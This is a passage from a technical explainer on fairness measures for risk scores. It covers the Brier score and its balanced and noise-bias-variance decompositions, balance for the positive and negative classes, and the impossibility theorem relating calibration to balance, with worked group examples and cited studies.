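Group B's Brier score is 0.32 × 0.34 + 0.68 × 0.075 = 0.16. This total doesn't show that group B's positives have more than twice the squared error of group A's, while its negatives have less than half.

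Prati and Johari proved which measures calculated from b, α and β are unaffected by the base rate. Copying all of a group's positives, or all of its negatives, any number of times changes the base rate but not the distribution of scores within each outcome. The measures that never change under this copying are exactly those that use α and β alone. The overall Brier score changes unless α and β are equal. Miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty generally change too, so reporting the decomposition doesn't remove the influence of the base rate. Outside this family, any quantity that depends only on the distributions of scores among positives and among negatives, such as the average score in each class, is also unaffected by the base rate.

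The result settles what to report if the aim is independence from the base rate, but α and β do not measure calibration. Group C is group A with nine times as many negatives for each positive, so α and β are the same in both groups. Comparing groups on α and β would flag B, which is calibrated, but not C, which is miscalibrated. Prati and Johari show that if any score value occurs among both positives and negatives, scores calibrated at one base rate are miscalibrated at every other. A measure that does not depend on the base rate therefore cannot detect this loss of calibration.

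The two uninformative groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.1 are another example. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but α and β are both 0.25 in the first, while α is 0.81 and β is 0.01 in the second. α and β behave much more like error rates. If every score is 0 or 1, α is the false negative rate and β is the false positive rate.

The balanced Brier score combines α and β into one number by adding or averaging them. Prati and Johari trace the split to earlier work by Byron Wallace and Issa Dahabreh, who wanted to expose models that underestimate the risk of rare outcomes. If 1% of patients have a disease and a model gives everyone a score of 0, the Brier score is 0.01, which looks excellent, but α is 1, the worst possible value.

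However, balancing means that forecasters no longer do best on average by reporting the true probability, the property for which Brier designed the score. Suppose a group has a base rate of 10% and nobody can tell its members apart. The correct score for everyone is then 0.1, which makes the average of α and β 0.41. Giving everyone 0.5 lowers that average to 0.25, so a developer who minimised the balanced score would overstate everyone's risk by 40 percentage points.

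Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) used the balanced score in a clinical study, *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*. They trained models on the health records of 97,403 patients at UCLA Health and checked the predictions against related diagnoses and dementia medication, because most patients had no definitive diagnosis. Their two baseline models treated everyone without a recorded Alzheimer's diagnosis as negative. Their method first identified likely positives and negatives among the undiagnosed patients, using separate criteria for each racial and ethnic group.

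Tran and colleagues added α and β to get a balanced score. Across white, African American, Latino and East Asian patients, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.25 for their method and from 0.80 to 0.88 for the baselines. The baselines' α alone also ranged from 0.80 to 0.88, so almost all of their error came from the positives. A positive patient with a score of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.81, which suggests that the baselines gave very low scores to most people with signs of dementia. An ordinary Brier score would have given positive patients only about a fifth of the weight.

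The balanced score revealed a serious failure. Tran and colleagues present it as a measure of calibration, but their calibration curves are better evidence of that. The new method had the lowest calibration error in those curves, with some overconfidence at higher scores. To compare fairness between groups, they used sensitivity, precision and other measures that depend on a threshold, not the balanced score.

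### Noise, bias and variance

A developer can know that a model predicts one group's outcomes less well without knowing how to improve it. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) addressed this in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* by splitting each group's loss by cause.

Let q be a person's risk given everything that the model can observe about them. A developer who trained the model repeatedly on different samples would get slightly different scores each time, so let S be the score from one sample and M the average over all samples. The expected squared error for this person is

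q(1 − q) + (M − q)² + E[(S − M)²].

The terms are noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible score for the given inputs. Bias is the squared distance between the model's average score and the best one, and here has nothing to do with prejudice. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample. If q is 0.2 and half of all training samples lead to a score of 0.2 and half to 0.4, M is 0.3 and the error is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.18.

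A group's loss is the sum of the average noise, bias and variance over its members, so the gap in loss between two groups is the sum of their gaps in these three terms. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions and for false positive and false negative rates. Variance can help in those cases, because when the typical prediction for someone is wrong, a model whose predictions vary from one training sample to another is right some of the time.

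More training data reduces variance, especially if it comes from the group with the higher variance. A more flexible model can reduce bias, for example when a straight line fits one group well and another badly. Reducing noise requires new variables that carry information about the outcome. Chen and colleagues also show that if noise differs between groups, a model without new information can equalise their losses only if it has more bias or variance than the best possible model. Many methods for making models fair therefore worsen predictions for the group that had the better ones. This is hard to defend in a hospital, where worse predictions can harm patients.

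One way to estimate how much more data would help is to train models on samples of increasing size n and fit a curve of the form c·n^(−k) + d to each group's loss. The first term approaches zero as n grows, leaving d, which is noise plus any bias that more data cannot remove. Separating the noise from the bias is difficult when there are many features, and the methods for doing so give only rough bounds.

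They applied this to three tasks. In the first, a model predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training sample from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that even with unlimited data, a gap of 0.04 would remain in false negative rates and 0.08 in false positive rates. By one estimate, the lowest achievable error rate was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women, so noise probably explains much of the remaining gaps. The model also missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, compared with 16% of high-earning men, which suggests that finer job categories might help.

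The second task was to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Error rates were very different for Hispanic and Black patients even though their death rates were similar, at 10.3% and 10.9%, so the base rate did not explain the difference. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In the third task, predicting book ratings from reviews, the mean squared error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. Chen and colleagues thought more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close that gap entirely.

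Their paper also contains the misreading described above. They call the income model "well-calibrated for both groups" and cite Brier scores of 0.13 for men and 0.06 for women, but those scores cannot establish calibration. Outside managerial jobs, 26% of the men and 9% of the women had high incomes. Predicting the base rate for each person's sex in this group would give Brier scores of 0.19 for men and 0.08 for women, which differ by more than the model's scores do.

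The same problem affects the interpretation of noise. For the two uninformative groups, the entire gap of 0.16 counts as noise, because nothing is known about anyone except their group. But this noise comes from the base rates, and it would be odd to call the model discriminatory for it. Chen and colleagues assume that the differences in loss they study are discriminatory, and then ask how to reduce them. Their method works well for that, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular gap is unfair.

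### Later work on group gaps

*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) uses the same split to analyse discrimination in models that learn partly from data without known outcomes. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) applies it to image classifiers. "Levelling down" means making groups equal by making the better-off group worse off, the danger that Chen and colleagues had identified.

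*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that errors in measuring a feature can create a gap between groups even if the errors are equally large for everyone. These errors flatten the line a model fits between the feature and the outcome, which pulls predictions towards the population average. Groups whose average is far from the population's then have larger prediction errors. The groups' relative sizes and internal variation also affect the gap. Measuring an existing feature more accurately can therefore narrow a gap, as can adding a new feature.

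Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, question whether we should expect a model to perform equally well across groups. If groups differ in their features or outcomes, even the best possible model will generally perform differently on them. They propose reweighting the people in each group so that the groups match on some variable before comparing performance. If a gap disappears after matching on the features, for example, the groups' different mixes of features explain it.

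Matching groups on the score itself is especially useful for the Brier score. If groups A, B and C are reweighted so that half of each has a score of 0.2 and half has 0.8, the Brier scores of A and B stay at 0.16, while that of C rises to 0.26. People with score s, of whom a share r turn out positive, have an average squared error of s² + r(1 − 2s), so once the scores match, any remaining gap must come from differences in r, which violate sufficiency. The test can still miss such violations, because differences at high and low scores can cancel, and at a score of 0.5 the error doesn't depend on r. Comparing the share of positives at each score directly is simpler and reveals more.

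None of these methods can detect a problem with the recorded outcomes. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the data misrepresent the population or measure the wrong thing, a model can fit them well and still be systematically wrong about one group. For example, Gao and colleagues illustrate Brier score parity with a care-management programme whose developers used the cost of care as a stand-in for the need for care. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Equal Brier scores for predicting cost would not have revealed this difference.

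## Balance for the positive class and for the negative class

Splitting a group's Brier score by outcome gives α, the mean squared error among positives, and β, the mean squared error among negatives. The two balance conditions are also defined separately for positives and negatives, but they compare groups' average scores instead of squared errors. In 2016, Kleinberg and colleagues listed them with calibration within groups as three properties that people might reasonably want from a fair risk score.

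### The two conditions

Balance for the positive class requires the people who turn out positive to have the same average score in every group:

E[S | Y = 1, G = g] = E[S | Y = 1, G = h], for every pair of groups g and h.

Balance for the negative class requires the same of the people who turn out negative:

E[S | Y = 0, G = g] = E[S | Y = 0, G = h], for every pair of groups g and h.

A score can meet one condition without the other. Groups A and B fail both.

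| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives with score 0.2 | 10 | 16 |
| Positives with score 0.8 | 40 | 16 |
| Average score of positives | 34/50 = 0.68 | 16/32 = 0.50 |
| Negatives with score 0.2 | 40 | 64 |
| Negatives with score 0.8 | 10 | 4 |
| Average score of negatives | 16/50 = 0.32 | 16/68 = 0.24 |

These gaps come from the mix of people in each group. Group B has more people with the low score, so low scorers make up half of its positives but only a fifth of group A's. This lowers the average score for group B's positives, even though a given score means the same thing in both groups.

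Kleinberg and colleagues defend balance by arguing that people who later behave the same way deserve comparable treatment. If the negatives in one group score higher than those in another, the higher-scoring negatives "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". This resembles an earlier principle from Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that an algorithm should treat similar people similarly. For balance, people count as similar if they have the same later outcome. But balance applies only to average scores. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, a woman who wants to see a certain advertisement should get the same score as a man who wants to see it. Balance would still hold if half of the interested women scored well above the interested men and half scored equally far below them.

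### Who loses from a gap

In a bail hearing, a high score makes detention more likely. Group A's negatives, who would not have reoffended, have an average score of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for group B's, so they face more needless detention. The gap among positives also works against group A. Its reoffenders average 0.68 and group B's average 0.50, so a judge is more likely to release a future reoffender from group B. Group A's reoffenders can object to this unequal leniency, though the victims of crimes committed after release may have a stronger objection.

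Different people are disadvantaged when a high score is a benefit. Suppose the score is the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Group B's positives are people who would repay, but their average score is lower than that of group A's positives, so lenders reject more of them or charge them more. Group A's negatives are people who would default, and they get credit more easily than group B's negatives, though a loan they cannot repay may leave them worse off.

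Medical screening combines the two cases. Gao and colleagues illustrate balance with a model that looks for lung cancer in chest X-rays. A high score helps a patient who has cancer, but it can send a healthy patient for an unnecessary biopsy. If men were group A and women group B, women with cancer would be more likely to go undiagnosed, and healthy men would be more likely to have an unnecessary biopsy. Each gap would harm a different sex, and it isn't obvious that the model would favour either one overall.

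### The link to error rates

If a score can only be 0 or 1, it is already a decision, and the average score of the positives is the share of them who get a 1. This is the true positive rate, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The average score of the negatives is the false positive rate. For scores between 0 and 1, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, call E[S | Y = 0] the generalized false positive rate and E[1 − S | Y = 1] the generalized false negative rate. Both rates are 0.32 for group A, while for group B they are 0.24 and 0.50, respectively.

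The names are apt, because the average score of the negatives equals the ordinary false positive rate averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1. Imagine raising the threshold t steadily from 0 to 1. It flags a person with score S until it reaches S, which is a fraction S of the way. In symbols, S is the integral over t of an indicator that equals 1 when S > t and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the negatives gives

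E[S | Y = 0] = ∫₀¹ P(S > t | Y = 0) dt,

and the expression inside the integral is the false positive rate at threshold t. The same argument shows that the average score of the positives is the average true positive rate.

| Threshold | Share of the range | False positive rate, group A | False positive rate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
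| 0.8 or above | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.32 | 0.24 |

*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) uses this identity to calculate a decision-maker's expected loss. Someone who picked a threshold at random, ignoring the costs of mistakes, would on average misclassify a share of people equal to the mean absolute error. The absolute error for a person with score S is S if they are in the negative class and 1 − S if they are in the positive class. Balance therefore means that, within each class, the mean absolute error is equal across groups.

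The mean squared errors α and β also average error rates over thresholds, but with unequal weights. β weights the false positive rate at threshold t by 2t, so negatives with very high scores affect it more than they affect the average score.

Nobody sets thresholds at random, so giving every threshold equal weight is hard to justify as a description of real decisions. Equal weighting makes more sense where decisions don't use a threshold. If an insurer charged customers in proportion to their scores, the average score of people who never made a claim would be proportional to their average charge. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that risk scores often go to a human expert who makes the decision. Different experts may use different thresholds, so a measure that doesn't depend on a single threshold is useful.

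Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, calculated both average scores and error rates for a logistic regression they trained to predict good credit from a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Since the data contained no single women, they compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, good credit | 0.72 | 0.72 |
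| True positive rate | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Average score, bad credit | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 0.70 | 0.55 |

Balance holds for the positive class but not the negative class, and the error rates show the same pattern. Men and women with good credit were equally likely to be classified as creditworthy, but men with bad credit were more likely than women with bad credit to be wrongly classified as creditworthy.

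The calibration results from the same model suggest the opposite bias at low scores. Among applicants with a score of about 0.1, all of the men had good credit but only 30% of the women did, so the score greatly understated these men's likelihood of good credit. These shares probably come from very few people, since most applicants had high scores. At scores of 0.6 and above, the shares for men and women were within 0.1 of each other. Still, someone who looked only at balance would conclude that the model favored men and would miss the men it underrated.

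### What an average hides

Two groups can have the same average score among negatives but very different false positive rates. Suppose every negative in group D scores 0.3, while in group E half of the negatives score 0 and half score 0.6.

| | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of negatives | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| False positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 50% |
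| β (mean squared error of negatives) | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Balance for the negative class holds exactly, yet a court with a threshold of 0.5 would flag none of group D's negatives and half of group E's. With a threshold of 0.2, it would flag a larger share of group D's negatives than of group E's. These differences cancel over all thresholds. β differs between the groups here because squaring gives extra weight to the scores of 0.6, but β is also an average and can hide other differences.

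The size of a gap in average scores also doesn't determine how much decisions differ between groups. If all negatives score 0.1 in one group and 0.4 in another, the gap is 0.3, but a threshold of 0.5 flags none of them. If they score 0.49 and 0.51 instead, the gap is 0.02, but the same threshold gives false positive rates of 0% and 100%. Anyone who knows which threshold a court or hospital uses should therefore check the error rates at that threshold rather than rely on balance.

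Balance also depends on the numerical scale of the scores. Suppose a developer replaces every score with its square. People stay in the same order, and moving the threshold from t to t² leaves every decision unchanged. But the negatives in groups D and E now average 0.09 and 0.18, so balance fails. Comparing averages makes sense only if equal steps on the scale matter equally, so that raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 is as serious as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

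This is a problem for COMPAS, whose scores are not probabilities. Pleiss and colleagues describe ProPublica's finding as a gap in average risk estimates between Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, but ProPublica's best-known figures were false positive rates at a single cut-off. The gap probably appears in the averages too, since the false positive rates also differed at the higher cut-off. But its size would depend on how much more risk a score of 7 represents than a 6, so the rates at a stated cut-off seem safer to report.

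### Separation, statistical parity and ranking

Separation implies both balance conditions, because groups whose score distributions match within each outcome also have matching averages. Groups D and E show that the reverse is false.

Balance and separation are equivalent, however, when scores have only two possible values. If everyone scores 0.2 or 0.8, the average score of the positives determines what share of them score 0.8, and likewise for the negatives. Groups A and C, for example, satisfy both criteria, because in each group the positives average 0.68 and the negatives 0.32.

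Gao and colleagues define separation for the decision instead of the score. Under that definition, separation at one threshold does not guarantee balance. The groups whose negatives score 0.1 and 0.4 have equal false positive rates at a threshold of 0.5 but different average scores. Groups D and E have equal average scores but different false positive rates. Balance is therefore a weaker form of separation only if separation is defined for the score.

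Kleinberg and colleagues also distinguish balance from a version of statistical parity that requires the average score over everyone in a group to be the same in every group. If the positives average y and the negatives average x in every group, a group with base rate b has an overall average of

by + (1 − b)x = x + b(y − x).

When both classes are balanced, a group's overall average score rises with its base rate whenever positives score higher than negatives on average. Groups A and C are balanced, but their overall averages are 0.50 and 0.36. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that balance for both classes is inconsistent with statistical parity when base rates differ. The one exception is a score with the same average for positives and negatives, such as one that gives everyone 0.4, which is useless for telling the two classes apart.

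Statistical parity is often undesirable in medicine. Gao and colleagues point out that multiple sclerosis is more common in women than in men, so a model with equal average scores for both sexes would have to understate the risk for women or overstate it for men. Under balance, women can have a higher average score overall, as long as women with the disease have the same average as men with the disease, and women without it have the same average as men without it.

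Unlike the balance conditions, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) depends only on the order of the scores. It measures how well a score ranks people, and equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.80 in group A and 0.72 in group B. Halving every score in group A leaves its AUC at 0.80 but lowers the average score from 0.68 to 0.34 for positives and from 0.32 to 0.16 for negatives. Two copies of group A, one with halved scores, would therefore have equal AUCs but fail both balance conditions.

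Balance doesn't guarantee equal AUCs either. Suppose all the positives in groups D and E score 0.5, and the negatives have the same average score in both groups, so both balance conditions hold. In group D, every negative scores below 0.5, so the AUC is 1. In group E, half of the negatives score above 0.5 and the other half score below it, so the AUC is 0.5, which is no better than ranking people at random.

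Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that which model is better can depend on whether the decision-maker uses the levels of the scores or only their ranking. On one dataset, a naive Bayes model (a simple probabilistic classifier) had an AUC of 0.79 and a Brier score of 0.33, while a decision tree had an AUC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.24. If the decision-maker treated the scores as probabilities, the tree had the lower expected loss (0.231, versus 0.328 for naive Bayes). If the decision-maker instead flagged a chosen proportion of people, starting with the highest scores, naive Bayes had the lower expected loss (0.188, versus 0.248 for the tree).

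Even if a programme only ranks people, comparing groups by AUC alone is a mistake when members of different groups are ranked on a single list, because the level of the scores then affects who is selected. Suppose a care programme has 50 places for the two copies of group A. The higher scores are 0.8 in the copy with the original scores and 0.4 in the other, so all 50 places go to the first copy. This disparity can be seen in the gap between the average scores but not in the AUCs within the groups, which are equal.

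### How researchers classify the three measures

Balance compares scores across groups among people with the same outcome, so it seems to belong with separation. Several surveys classify it that way, but others group it with calibration or omit it.

Verma and Rubin sort fairness measures by the data needed to compute them. Their heading "predicted probabilities and actual outcome" covers calibration and both balance conditions, since these use the score directly instead of a yes-or-no decision. They compare their balance results with the true and false positive rates, and they do not call balance a kind of calibration.

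*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) lists the same measures under the same heading, but also matches each to its closest criterion, with the calibration measures under sufficiency and the balance conditions under a relaxed form of separation. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) also treats both balance conditions as relaxations of separation, and Gao and colleagues list them among separation-based criteria.

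Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, classify balance as "score-based", separate from their "calibration-based metrics", and leave its underlying criterion blank. Leaving it blank seems too cautious, because they define separation for the score, and balance follows directly from that definition. Their wording could also confuse readers. They introduce calibration-based metrics as ones that take the predicted score into account, which is equally true of balance. Elsewhere they describe calibration as a requirement for similar false positive rates, which is an error-rate criterion.

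Surveys cover Brier score parity in less detail. Gao and colleagues put it under "other criteria", along with equal overall accuracy. *Fairmetrics* (2025), a paper about a package for the statistical language R, instead describes it as "evaluating differences in calibration". *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) classifies measures under independence (decisions unrelated to group), separation, sufficiency and accuracy. Its table omits the balance conditions and Brier score parity because it covers measures of decisions, not scores.

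When scores can only be 0 or 1, balance for the positive class becomes equal true positive rates, and balance for the negative class becomes equal false positive rates. Both are forms of separation. The squared error becomes 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so Brier score parity becomes equal overall accuracy. This supports Gao and colleagues' classification of the measures, and it would put Brier score parity under accuracy in the scheme that Grazioso and colleagues use.

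The label "calibration-based" probably has more than one origin. Kleinberg and colleagues presented balance and calibration together, and later surveys grouped them because both use scores. The Brier score contains a miscalibration term, so it is easy to mistake the whole score for a test of calibration. People may then have treated a description of the data these measures use as a claim about what they test.

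That claim is wrong for balance. The scores are calibrated for groups A and B but not balanced between them, while they are balanced between groups A and C even though they are badly miscalibrated for group C. When groups have different base rates, calibration and both kinds of balance can hold together only if prediction is perfect, so equal average scores within each class can be a sign that one group's scores are miscalibrated.

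## How calibration, the Brier score and balance constrain one another

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.5 to everyone in two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Every squared error is 0.25, so both groups have a Brier score of 0.25. In each group, the average score is 0.5 for both positives and negatives. The model therefore satisfies Brier score parity and both balance conditions, yet it overstates the second group's risk by 0.3.

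Groups A and C also match on all three measures, and their score, unlike a constant one, separates positives from negatives reasonably well. It still overstates group C's risk by 0.26 on average. Equal values on all three measures are therefore no evidence of calibration.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove more generally that whatever finite list of fairness criteria a model satisfies, the groups can still differ in ways that violate some further criterion. Their standard is very demanding because it counts any difference between the groups' data, even one that nobody would call unfair. Calibration, however, is a further criterion that people have reason to care about, and once it holds, the Brier score and the two balance measures lose most of their independence.

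### What calibration fixes within a group

In a calibrated group, the people with score s have an average squared error of s(1 − s). The negatives are a share 1 − s of these people and each has a score of s, so their scores add up to s(1 − s) per person with that score. The positives are a share s and each falls short of 1 by 1 − s, so their shortfalls also add up to s(1 − s) per person. Since this is true at every score, three totals for the whole group are equal: the squared errors, the negatives' scores, and the amounts by which the positives fall short of 1. In groups A and B, each of these totals is 16.

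Let b be the group's base rate and BS its Brier score. Dividing the totals by the number of people in each class gives

average score of negatives = BS/(1 − b),

average score of positives = 1 − BS/b.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BS/(1 − b) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Actual average of negatives | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 1 − BS/b | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.60 |
| Actual average of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

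The formulas work for groups A and B, which are calibrated. For group C they give a negative average, which is impossible for scores between 0 and 1. The base rate and the Brier score are therefore enough to show that group C is miscalibrated.

Scores can match these formulas without being calibrated. Suppose a group has equal numbers of people with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the shares of positives among them are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. No score equals its share of positives, but the errors at different scores cancel, so the Brier score is 0.19 and the average score is 0.38 for negatives and 0.62 for positives, exactly as the formulas require.

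In a calibrated group, subtracting the average score of the negatives from the average score of the positives gives 1 − BS/(b(1 − b)), which is the skill score. It is 0.36 in group A and 0.26 in group B.

Pleiss and colleagues plot the same relationship with the average score of the negatives on the horizontal axis and the positives' average shortfall on the vertical axis. All calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line with slope (1 − b)/b, which is 1 for group A and about 2.1 for group B. The line starts at the origin, where prediction is perfect, and ends where everyone's score is the base rate. Moving along the line raises or lowers both kinds of error, so we can't reduce one by accepting more of the other while keeping the score calibrated.

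If two calibrated groups have the same Brier score, the group with the higher base rate has the higher average score among both its negatives and positives. This is the pattern in groups A and B and in the COMPAS error rates.

### Scores that are not calibrated

In 1982 the psychologist J. Frank Yates published a decomposition of the Brier score that involves the two class averages and does not require calibration. It starts from the fact that the mean of a square equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Applied to S − Y, and with s̄ for the group's average score, this gives

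BS = Var(S) + b(1 − b) − 2Cov(S, Y) + (s̄ − b)².

The covariance Cov(S, Y) is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when high scores tend to go with positive outcomes. If x is the average score of the negatives and y that of the positives, the covariance is E[SY] − s̄b = by − b(by + (1 − b)x) = b(1 − b)(y − x). A larger y − x therefore lowers the Brier score if the other terms stay the same.

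| | Group A | Group B | Group C | 0.5 for everyone, base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of outcomes, b(1 − b) | 0.250 | 0.218 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| Variance of scores | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0 |
| Squared gap between average score and base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.066 | 0.090 |
| Minus twice the covariance | −0.180 | −0.115 | −0.065 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.250 |

The manual entry for *brier*, a command in the statistics package Stata, works through a local pundit's forecasts for 20 games played by a basketball team. The team won 65% of them, but the pundit's average forecast of a win was only 48%. The Brier score was 0.2275 + 0.0438 + 0.0294 − 0.1179 = 0.1828. It follows that the pundit's forecasts averaged 0.57 for the games the team won and 0.31 for the games it lost. A calibrated forecaster with the same Brier score would have averaged 0.72 and 0.52. The gap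 between the pundit's two averages was wider than that forecaster's would have been, but the pundit was too pessimistic about both wins and losses.

*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes how Yates split the variance of the scores into a part that comes from the distance between the class averages, b(1 − b)(y − x)², and the variance within the classes. Yates considered the between-class part beneficial, since no forecaster can keep the averages apart without it. Stata calls the within-class part "excess" variance, and its manual suggests that an excess above 0.01 or 0.02 may mean that a forecaster is attempting too much. (The manual's list of formulas labels the excess as the minimum.) This rule of thumb seems wrong for risk scores, because Group A's excess is 0.058 even though its scores are perfectly calibrated and rounding them towards the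 middle would make them worse.

Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, deals with a related confusion. Reducing the variance of the scores looks like an improvement in Yates's formula, but someone who reduces it to zero gives everyone the same score and loses the covariance too. With σ for a standard deviation, the square root of a variance, the rearranged formula is

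BS = (σ_S − σ_Y)² + 2(σ_Sσ_Y − Cov(S, Y)) + (s̄ − b)².

None of these terms can be negative, so a perfect score requires all of them to be zero. They are 0.04, 0.12 and 0 for group A, and 0.001, 0.093 and 0.066 for group C. The third term for group C reflects the overstated risk.

Excess variance is the important quantity when comparing groups. Two groups with the same base rate and the same class averages can still have different Brier scores, because scores can be more spread out within the classes of one group. This cannot happen if the scores are calibrated in both groups, because the base rate and either class average together then determine the Brier score.

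### The impossibility theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that calibration within groups and both balance conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly. The formulas for calibrated groups give a short proof. Suppose the scores are calibrated in groups 1 and 2, each of which contains both positives and negatives. Balance for the negative class means that

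BS₁/(1 − b₁) = BS₂/(1 − b₂),

and balance for the positive class means that

BS₁/b₁ = BS₂/b₂.

If the Brier scores are above zero, dividing one equation by the other gives b₁/(1 − b₁) = b₂/(1 − b₂), so the base rates are equal. If one Brier score is zero, so is the other, and every score equals the actual outcome.

Their own proof looks at total scores. In a calibrated group of N people with μ positives, the scores add up to μ, because at each score the total equals the number of positives. If the negatives average x and the positives average y in both groups, then each group must satisfy

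(N − μ)x + μy = μ.

For groups with the base rates of A and B, the equations are 50x + 50y = 50 and 68x + 32y = 32. These lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where every negative has a score of 0 and every positive has a score of 1. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide and there are many solutions.

This argument needs only one consequence of calibration, that a group's average score equals its base rate, so it also applies to scores that are wrong at every level but right on average. Stewart and colleagues weakened the condition further in 2024, according to Matsui Smola and Smola, to require only that the average score miss the base rate by the same amount in both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then gives (b₁ − b₂)(y − x − 1) = 0, so y − x must be 1 if the base rates differ. Giving everyone 0.5 escapes the theorem only because 0.5 equals one group's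 base rate and is 0.3 above the other's.

The theorem applies whether the scores come from judges, doctors or software, and whether or not they use group membership. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a test for carriers of a disease that is more common among women. Unless the test is perfect, its probabilities must be skewed for at least one sex, or average scores must differ between the sexes among healthy people or among carriers.

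When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can satisfy at most one of Brier score parity, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Suppose group A keeps its calibrated scores, and another calibrated group has a base rate of 0.4. The second group would need a Brier score of 0.16 for parity, 0.192 for balance for the negative class, and 0.128 for balance for the positive class. The average of a group's calibrated scores is its base rate, so groups with different base rates cannot have equal average scores even if prediction is perfect.

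Calibration conflicts with balance, which compares average scores, but it does not rule out equal error rates at a particular threshold. Suppose the group with a base rate of 0.4 has 100 people, of whom 56 have a score of 0.14 and 44 have a score of 0.73. If 8 of the 56 and 32 of the 44 turn out positive, the scores are calibrated, apart from rounding. At a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 12/60 = 0.20 and the false negative rate is 8/40 = 0.20, the same as in group A. Balance still fails because the average score is 0.26 for negatives, compared with 0.32 in group A, and 0.61 for positives, compared with 0.68 in group A.

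Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, work out which yes-or-no decisions can come from calibrated scores in this way. In each group, the share of positives among flagged people must be at least as high as the cut-off, and the share among everyone else must be below it. The example meets this condition, but a flag means something different in the two groups: 80% of flagged people turn out positive in group A and only 73% in the other. Chouldechova's version of the impossibility result covers this case. If p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

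FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. Two groups with equal values of PPV, FPR and FNR must therefore have equal base rates, unless the flags are perfect or catch nobody.

### When base rates are equal

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all the conditions, but they don't guarantee it. In the earlier example, two calibrated groups were each half positive, with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the first and 0.4 and 0.6 in the second. The Brier scores differed because the first group was better predicted. Balance fails too, because the negatives average 0.32 in the first group and 0.48 in the second, and the positives average 0.68 and 0.52. For calibrated groups with the same base rate, Brier score parity and the two balance conditions either all hold or all fail, because each balance condition holds exactly when the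 Brier scores are equal.

When the groups have equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate satisfies every condition, but it is useless for decisions about individuals. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore asked when an informative score can also satisfy them. Suppose one informative, calibrated score gives positives in group 1 a higher average than positives in group 2, and another does the reverse. Using each score for a random share of people, in the right proportion, produces an informative score that is both calibrated and balanced. If every informative, calibrated score favours the same group, no such combination exists.

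Requiring a calibrated score to be balanced makes prediction worse unless the most accurate score is already balanced, which it usually isn't. The most accurate score gives people with the same recorded features their actual share of positives, and any other calibrated score discards information. A balanced score can also be hard to find. If people with identical features must get identical scores, deciding whether an informative balanced score exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

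### An accounting identity

The impossibility theorem does not establish how large the violations have to be. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) gives an exact answer for scores that are calibrated overall, meaning that among everyone with score s, in both groups combined, a share s turn out positive. These scores may still be miscalibrated within each group, for example too low for one and too high for the other.

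The identity adds up gaps between the two groups, always subtracting the second group's figure from the first's:

- Imbalance is the gap in average scores among positives, plus the same gap among negatives. Each has a weight equal to the class's share of the population, multiplied by the two groups' shares of that class.
- Miscalibration is the gap in the share of positives among people with the same score, added up over all scores. The weights work in the same way, with scores in place of classes.

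If d is the first group's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives, then

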